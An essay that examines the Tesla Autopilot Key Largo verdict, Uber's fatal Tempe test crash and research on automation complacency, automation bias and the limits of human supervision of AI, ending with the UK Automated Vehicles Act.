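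Then McGee dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The road ahead ended in a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo were standing beside a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tesla detected the stop sign, the painted stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with a visual alert but no stated cause. The car ran through the junction and hit the side of the Tahoe, which struck the couple, killing Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Angulo.

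McGee told the emergency operator, "I dropped my phone." He later accepted that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance that took about 11 seconds to cover at his speed.

The main factual dispute was whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the car's automatic speed control and emergency brakes. Both sides accepted that Autopilot stays engaged when a driver presses the pedal by 20%, and that McGee pressed it no further than that. They also disagreed about what McGee had expected from the car. He testified that he knew it was not self-driving and would not stop at signs, but that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car.

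### Where drivers could use Autopilot

Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if it is not reasonably safe because the manufacturer did not adopt a reasonable alternative that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The plaintiffs described a better design, although they could have relied on the consumer-expectation test alone, which does not require one.

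Their first theory was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not built for. This theory depends on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving feature "is specifically designed to function". These can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the kind of traffic. Tesla accepted this definition but called it incomplete for a Level 2 system, where the driver decides when it is appropriate to switch the feature on.

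The owner's manual described Autosteer as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". One of the plaintiffs' experts, the forensic engineer Alan Moore, said Card Sound Road differed from such roads because it had cross traffic, sharp curves, cyclists, pedestrians and a toll booth, and no central divider. The other expert, Mary Cummings, who specializes in the safety of autonomous systems, read the manual to mean that only barriers on or near freeways and highways would be labeled in the data used to train the car's vision system. The system might therefore fail to recognize what was in front of the car on a country road.

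Tesla could have enforced its own limit on where drivers used Autopilot. Moore found that the car could determine its location and what type of road it was on, and one of Tesla's experts conceded that the company could have confined Autopilot to its intended roads in 2019. Restricting a feature by location is called geofencing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, had recommended it to Tesla and five other carmakers after an earlier fatal crash involving Autopilot, but Tesla did not respond.

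In a motion filed four weeks after the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that more than 70 models had driver-assistance systems in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT6, had a geofence. The Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so its manufacturer had to select roads where that was safe. Tesla's system used cameras to follow lane markings, and Tesla expected drivers to keep hold of the wheel. Tesla also argued that geofencing would have made the system unavailable on roads where it improved safety.

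The comparison with other models is a good argument that Tesla followed industry practice, but in Florida following industry practice is only evidence that a product is sound. Tesla's technical argument is weaker, because the car already treated Card Sound Road differently from a highway when it limited cruise control to 45 mph. Tesla also did not leave every decision about safe use to the driver, since Autosteer would not engage if a door was open, the seat belt was unfastened or the headlights were off.

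### How Autopilot checked for attention

The plaintiffs' second theory was that Autopilot did too little to keep its driver attentive. They argued that a manufacturer that relies on human supervision has to check that the supervision is taking place. They had support from the NTSB, whose chair had acknowledged that a system that seems highly reliable can make its operator less watchful, an effect called automation complacency.

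In 2019 Autopilot measured the small turning force that a driver's hand puts on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and then sounded a chime. After three warnings it locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. But a driver could regain access by stopping, shifting into Park and then back into Drive.

McGee did this often. In the three months he owned the car, he had 23 strikeouts, roughly one per commute, and a warning about every ten miles. Autopilot was on for 84% to 91% of his driving time, and after a strikeout he turned it back on in two and a half minutes on average. On the day of the crash, he had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's systems recorded all of this, but the company did not train him or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

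Moore proposed that each strikeout should disable Autopilot for a week. Tesla objected that the pattern of strikeouts would then have been different, so nobody could tell whether Autopilot would have been off on 25 April. The judge called this objection persuasive but thought the jury should decide it. Three months is only about 13 weeks, so a driver with McGee's habits would have spent most of that time without Autopilot unless he changed them. Either losing Autopilot or changing his habits would have made the crash less likely. Moore's other evidence was weak. His "empirical study" consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. But Tesla has since introduced a suspension of this kind, and the judge noted that the company would struggle to argue that it had done so without considering the safety benefit.

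The torque sensor also could not detect whether a driver was watching the road. Tesla pointed out that McGee had a hand on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds, so a stricter hands-on check would have changed nothing. The plaintiffs used the same fact against the design, because the sensor registered McGee as attentive while he was looking at the floor. A camera that followed his face might have caught this, though according to Tesla only four cars on the market had such cameras. The NTSB had already called steering torque a "poor surrogate" for a driver's engagement after investigating the earlier crash.

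In a later investigation, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, found that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for how much of the driving it took over. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 but still did not confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA opened another investigation after 20 crashes in recalled cars. Tesla argued that an opinion reached years after the crash could not show what design was reasonable in 2019. The NTSB's earlier warnings are better evidence of that.

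A third design theory was that the car should have braked or sounded an alarm, since it had detected the obstacles. One of them was a stop sign 61 metres ahead, a distance the car would cover in about 2.2 seconds. Tesla said the detections came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and had no connection to the brakes. It said emergency braking in 2019 was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and that a system that also reacted to objects beside the road would have braked for phantom threats and caused other crashes. Tesla tested the top-rated cars of that year and reported that none could have avoided the collision.

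This was probably the plaintiffs' weakest theory under the risk-utility test, because they could not name a car that would have stopped. The consumer-expectation test did not require such an example, and the jury could consider what an ordinary buyer would expect after hearing Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, say in 2016 that the radar would detect anything large or dense and start to brake.

### The warnings, and the claims that failed

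The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn McGee adequately. Tesla replied that it had no duty to warn drivers of the danger of not watching the road, because that danger is obvious to every driver. Judge Bloom asked instead whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and she thought reasonable people could differ on that. The name "Autopilot" overstated what the car could do. In a survey that Tesla had commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, believed that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Two days before the crash, Musk had said that the system would need to check for hands on the wheel for perhaps another six months.

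The car displayed messages telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The judge regarded these as closer to instructions than to warnings because they did not mention injury or death. The owner's manual mentioned both repeatedly, in language that seemed clear to her, but McGee had never read it. In Florida that normally defeats a claim that a warning was inadequate, unless the manufacturer is responsible for the user's failure to read it. The manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings testified that drivers had difficulty reaching the warnings. That was enough to send the claim to the jury. The evidence that Tesla was responsible for McGee's failure to read the manual looks thin, though, because according to Tesla, he testified that he had not read the printed manuals of his other cars either.

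The judge dismissed two other claims. One was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires the injured person to have relied on a false statement. McGee may have been misled, but neither Benavides Leon nor Angulo had relied on anything Tesla said.

The other dismissed claim alleged a manufacturing defect, meaning an error in making this particular car. The plaintiffs had no evidence that the car's software differed from what Tesla intended. They argued that experts had not yet settled how to classify mistakes in developing AI, and asked the judge to wait. She called the argument specious. With a locked model, every car running the same release has the same flaw, so the flaw is one of design. A self-learning car could come to differ from otherwise identical cars, but a manufacturing-defect claim would still be difficult because Florida law requires the defect to have existed when the product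 left the manufacturer.

### Tesla's case that the driver alone was to blame

Much of Tesla's argument rests on undisputed facts. McGee admitted that watching the road and stopping at the sign were his job, with or without Autopilot. He drove the route two or three times a week and had always stopped at that junction by pressing the brake himself. Before the crash, he was speeding and looking at the floor. The experts on both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and that in the last five seconds McGee was in a better position than Tesla to prevent it.

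McGee had also overridden Autopilot, which would have kept the car at 45 mph, by pressing the accelerator to drive at 62. Tesla argued that while his foot was on the accelerator, he was commanding the car to go, and no consumer would expect it to stop. By Tesla's count, he received one audible alert and four visual ones in the final 75 seconds. The court's account has no alerts between the one about braking, 66 seconds before the impact, and the one at the very end. If both accounts are right, nearly all of these alerts came more than a minute before the crash, when McGee could still have dealt with them easily.

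Causation is also in question, because people used phones at the wheel long before Autopilot existed, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. Moore conceded that McGee could have been distracted and hit the Tahoe in a car without Autopilot. Cummings conceded that any statement about what McGee would have done was speculative, and that no study showed Tesla drivers reaching for dropped objects more often than other drivers. A geofence would have switched off the steering assistance, but it would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator or handling his phone.

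Tesla also warned about the effects on other manufacturers. Any safety feature, including the seat belt, may encourage a few people to take risks, and a manufacturer that has to pay whenever that happens may decide not to offer the feature. This argument's strength depends on how much safer Autopilot makes driving overall. Tesla had published figures showing a large benefit, but the plaintiffs maintained that those figures misrepresented the true accident rates.

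### The plaintiffs' answer: foreseeable and recorded misuse

The plaintiffs accepted that McGee was at fault, but argued that an accident can have more than one legal cause and that a manufacturer has to guard against carelessness it can foresee. In Florida, a plaintiff has to show that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury, but not that it was the only factor or even the main one.

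On this view, McGee's carelessness was a predictable result of the design. Autopilot drove well enough for long enough that he stopped paying attention, and it let him do so on a road where it was more likely to fail. The plaintiffs said Tesla had known since 2016 that drivers were misusing the system in this way. Tesla also had a log of McGee's 23 strikeouts. Manufacturers usually have to anticipate misuse, but Tesla could observe it in a particular car as it happened.

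The logs also weaken Tesla's point about the last five seconds. By then only McGee could have prevented the crash, but Tesla had already had three months to act on his record and years to change the design. McGee and Tesla each met only part of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. McGee accepted responsibility but overestimated Autopilot, while Tesla knew Autopilot's limits but expected the driver to answer for them.

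Causation remains the harder part of the plaintiffs' case, because no one can test how McGee would have driven that evening without Autopilot. The claim that he would have been more careful rests on inferences two experts drew from his habits. Judge Bloom held that those inferences were reasonable enough for a jury to weigh.

### How the award adds up

The jury awarded $329 million, according to the trade report *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*. This included $129 million for the victims' losses and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant. McGee was not a party to the trial because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, but the jury still assigned him a share of the fault. Tesla owes only its own 33% share of the losses, or about $42.6 million. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* divides that sum into $19.5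 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Tesla also owes all of the punitive damages, which brings its total to about $243 million.

Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. If the court multiplies the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the cap is $387 million and would not reduce the punitive award. Tesla wants the court to multiply only its own share, which would limit the punitive damages to about $128 million. It has also asked for larger cuts, arguing that the Constitution forbids so large a punishment and that the jury overvalued the losses.

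| Outcome | Tesla's share of the losses | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict as it stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| No punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
| No punitive damages, losses revalued at $69m | $22.8m | $0 | $22.8m |

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash* (2026). It would pay less than that only if it avoided most or all of the punitive damages.

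The punitive damages are open to challenge. In a case about a car's design, Florida allows them only for "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". In February 2025 a state appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, because it considered the technology state of the art. Judge Bloom said that case was different because the plaintiffs had less evidence of what Tesla knew and could have fixed. Tesla argues that the evidence in the two cases was essentially the same.

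Tesla also objects that the jury heard accusations that the company had hidden the car's data after the crash. Tesla says the judge had found no bad faith and later ruled the matter irrelevant to punitive damages, yet Cummings told the press that the jury had punished Tesla for a cover-up. If Cummings is right, the jury awarded part of the $200 million for Tesla's conduct after the crash rather than for Autopilot's design.

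### An earlier trial and the appeal

In 2023, Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points to two differences in that earlier case: the driver had been drinking, and the claim concerned the driver's own crash. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had never chosen to rely on Autopilot. A jury may find it easier to leave a loss with a careless driver than with the people that driver hit. But the evidence in the two trials also differed, so comparing them cannot establish how much this mattered.

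Further verdicts would help, but Tesla has been settling. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Tesla reached a confidential settlement over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver. A jury there would again have had to consider a driver's own death, this time with claims about how Tesla marketed the system.

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the Key Largo verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

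The attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the three-to-one cap, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the verdict could stifle innovation, as Kang's *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (2026) reported in July. The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee and that defects led to the crash, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported Tesla's latest argument that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car.

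## Can people supervise a machine that usually works?

Rafaela Vasquez supervised automated cars for a living and had three weeks of training in it, whereas the driver in the Key Largo crash had none. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Vasquez was alone in a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system when the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, described it as the first recorded death involving a self-driving vehicle.

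### The Tempe crash

Uber wrote the driving software and ran the test cars, so it was both manufacturer and operator. On mapped routes, the system did all the steering, accelerating and braking. Vasquez, the backup driver, had to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official accident report, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the driver.

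| Time before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg by radar and labels her a vehicle | Has just looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.2 to 2.5 seconds | Switches the label between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, and does not predict that she will enter the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 seconds | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
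| 1.2 seconds | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. Its system had failed to predict her path partly because it discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's backup drivers regularly encountered such people and trained for them.

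Uber had left much of the emergency braking to the backup driver because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard and the driver had a chance to take over. It gave no alert at the start of that second. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it would merely soften the impact.

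Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brakes during automated driving, because the two sets of radar were likely to interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Assuming perfect sensors, the factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three.

That left Vasquez as the last safeguard. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash. But Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes.

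The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed several contributing factors, including Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It criticized Uber most, for assessing risk inadequately, supervising its drivers ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency.

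About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. From those it did review, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban in less than a year, dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in the field.

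The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019, Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. Polk had taken the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. In 2020 the local office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

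### Complacency, bias and Bainbridge's ironies

Automation complacency, the decline in watchfulness at issue in the Key Largo trial, also occurs outside cars. Researchers have found it in air traffic control and simulated industrial plants, and the NTSB has linked it to the grounding of a passenger ship. It worsens as machines become more reliable, because a person who has rarely seen a failure has little reason to expect one. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in automated mode.

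Automation bias differs from complacency. A complacent nurse does not look at the pain pump, while a nurse with automation bias looks, sees a dose that seems too high for the patient, and gives it because the pump recommended it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes people making this error because they overlook signs that the machine is wrong or because they consider it better than their own judgement. The difference matters for design because a camera that tracks where someone is looking can reveal complacency but not automation bias.

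*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why supervision fails, predates both crashes by decades. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers, Bainbridge observed, automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which can be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The people in the control room then have to watch for faults and take over when one occurs, and automation makes them worse at both.

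Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Bainbridge concluded that monitoring has to be left to an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made workers keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, people may accept a software agent's approval prompts without noticing what they are approving.

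Taking over requires skill and up-to-date knowledge, and a person who only watches loses both. When workers controlled a plant by hand, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its state. Someone who must take over without warning has no time to do this. The fault is also likely to be unusual, so the person needs more skill than average despite having had less practice.

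Bainbridge's deepest objection is that the human supervisor is given "an impossible task". If a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the work, the supervisor has no reliable way to tell which of the computer's decisions to reject.

The half-hour limit does not explain what Vasquez did, because the television show was already playing when the car left the garage. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency, which would fit someone who had learned over months that the car rarely needed her. But she also deliberately broke a rule. Experiments can better isolate the machine's effect, because researchers can knowingly give wrong advice to attentive people.

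### Experts given wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, breaks down the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

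| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not show how often radiologists make mistakes in practice, because the study used no real AI and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. If a product were wrong only 2% of the time and very experienced radiologists reacted to its errors in the same way, their overall accuracy would be about 0.7 percentage points lower than with a product that was always right. The loss could be larger, because people may be less alert to rare errors.

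*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without help from a working AI. Across 5,264 assisted readings, the diagnosis changed from wrong to right in 477 and from right to wrong in 32, a large net benefit.

But in the same trial, the pathologists missed most of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong in 120 readings, and in 93 of them the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI's help, so deference to the AI explains only the other 12. The same cases may be difficult for both people and machines. If so, even a supervisor who judges independently will miss many of the machine's errors.

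AI advice did worse in another pathology experiment, introducing more errors than it corrected. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and introducing one in 38. Harmful switches were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

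Experience helps people resist the AI's errors in some tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly flagged scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% when they saw its marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. With three readers in each group, this is weak evidence that the AI's errors don't sway experts, especially since they did sway the experienced radiologists in the mammography study.

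A short course in AI may not be enough to protect doctors from an AI's errors. In a 2025 trial that NEJM Clinician summarized, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Doctors whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice was error-free. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a more hopeful result for doctors, whose diagnostic accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while laypeople's fell by about 21%.

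Part of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to a second opinion. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Bad advice reduced doctors' accuracy whichever label it had. A product, however, can give a second opinion thousands of times a day.

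*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested human oversight outside medicine. In the study, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The AI Act classes these uses as high-risk, and people supervising real decisions would have no correct answers to check the AI against either.

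### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on how people and AI perform together, counting both the errors that people catch and those they introduce. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Differences are measured in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

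People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both, by 0.46, when people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI outperformed people.

One set of experiments within the analysis used the same kind of interface for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
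|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds were probably also good at judging when the AI had misidentified one. People assessing hotel reviews did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject, which is the kind of supervision Bainbridge called an impossible task.

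The pattern still holds with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer studies, and by October 2026 had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

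That missing test is often the important one for product safety, because a manufacturer that adds a supervisor to a dosing model needs to know whether the pump then harms fewer patients than it would by itself. These averages do not settle the matter for any particular product, since they combine speed, accuracy and creative quality. They are also a poor guide to rare disasters, where one intervention may outweigh many small mistakes. But they undermine the assumption that a human check can only help, because a supervisor is more likely to make a product worse as the product overtakes them.

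### Skills that fade

Supervisors may also become less capable over time. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that the first people to watch automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running plants manually, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found signs of lost skill within months. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations performed without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

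The study covered 1,443 patients but did not assign them at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If the loss is real, it weakens a safeguard that regulators rely on, because a doctor with full authority to disregard the AI may be less able to manage without it than before it was introduced.

### Green on legitimacy and Elish on blame

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, concluded from similar evidence that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that most assign people functions they cannot perform. Such policies legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can answer every concern about an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. They also let the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to that official.

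Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. Both would then go to democratic review. The equivalent for a product would be to test the pump and the nurse together before sale against a numerical threshold, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not set.

Green's argument is strongest where oversight substitutes for a safe design, as it did at Uber, which accepted weak emergency braking on the assumption that an attentive person would compensate. The argument is weaker where the machine is safe enough alone and the supervisor is an extra precaution, though the hotel reviews show that extra precautions can have drawbacks.

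In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the nearest human can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compared this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the workers' mistakes, but a light on the control panel had misled them. It showed only that a valve had received the command to close, not whether it had closed.

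Tempe fits the description in that Vasquez was the only person convicted, while the engineers and managers who had removed the other safeguards faced no charges. But Vasquez had broken a clear rule, and she probably would have prevented the crash if she had been watching the road. Elish's idea still applies when the person is at fault, because blaming them for one obvious failure can hide the less visible ones that made it so dangerous. The person does not always take all the blame, though, and the Key Largo jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla.

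### Remedies and what they have achieved

A company can check whether people are paying attention. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars and installed a camera that alerts the driver and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB concluded that these changes "begin to address" the problem, but gave no figures on whether drivers noticed hazards sooner. Uber had also limited its tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the camera's effect would be hard to isolate.

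A check on attention does not ensure that a person thinks about what they see. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to force people to think. Their 199 participants chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown an explanation, but they still accepted some. They also liked these designs least, so a manufacturer that adopts them may lose customers to one that does not.

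Explanations are more popular but less reliable. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in their 2024 analysis. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but this comparison was exploratory and cannot establish cause. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 111 medical students in which misleading AI explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment in which showing clinicians a visual explanation did not remove the harm from biased recommendations.

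Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously and monitor unusual changes, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until the fault is out of control. Uber's car instead changed Herzberg's label repeatedly without alerting the driver. An alarm at the start of the one-second delay would probably have come too late for the driver, since the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop even under full braking. An alarm three seconds earlier, when the labels were already changing, might have helped, but only if such alarms were rare enough for drivers to take them seriously.

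Another approach is to give people fewer cases and concentrate their effort on the difficult ones. Sweden's MASAI trial tested this in breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI scored the images of half the women for risk. Two radiologists read the images with the highest score, and one read the rest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this cut the number of readings by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system. The AI also marked suspicious areas, so the sorting may not explain all of the improvement. Every woman still had a human reader, so the trial does not show what would happen without one.

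In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations also performed better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. Their 2024 analysis had included only three such experiments, too few to detect an effect. Bainbridge's warning applies here too, because taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. For example, a radiologist who sees only suspicious scans may become worse at recognizing normal ones.

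People and AI can still work well together. In a recent trial with 70 clinicians, diagnostic accuracy was 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI gave its opinion before the clinician and 82% when it gave its opinion afterwards. According to *AI Consilium*, however, clinicians working with the AI did not prove better than the AI alone. The trial therefore supports giving doctors AI, but it does not establish that a doctor makes the AI safer.

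Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response rather than a human supervisor. If engineers cannot achieve this and a failure would be unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the plant. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, left the Volvo's emergency braking system switched on and changed its software to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and the car did not hit Herzberg.

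## Driverless cars and the United Kingdom's transfer of responsibility

If people cannot reliably supervise a machine that usually works, lawmakers can stop relying on them to do so, as the British Parliament has chosen to do for cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies mainly to England, Wales and Scotland, the person behind the wheel of an approved self-driving car no longer has to watch the road, and a company is responsible for how the car drives. The central parts of the Act are not yet in force. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the car's insurer to compensate victims before any dispute about the cause is settled.

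### What the government has to approve

The transport secretary may authorise a single car or a whole type if it passes the "self-driving test". The car must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. Travelling autonomously means that equipment, not a person, controls the car's motion, and that nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Tesla's Autopilot and Uber's test car in Tempe would not meet the monitoring condition, because both relied on a person to be ready to brake.

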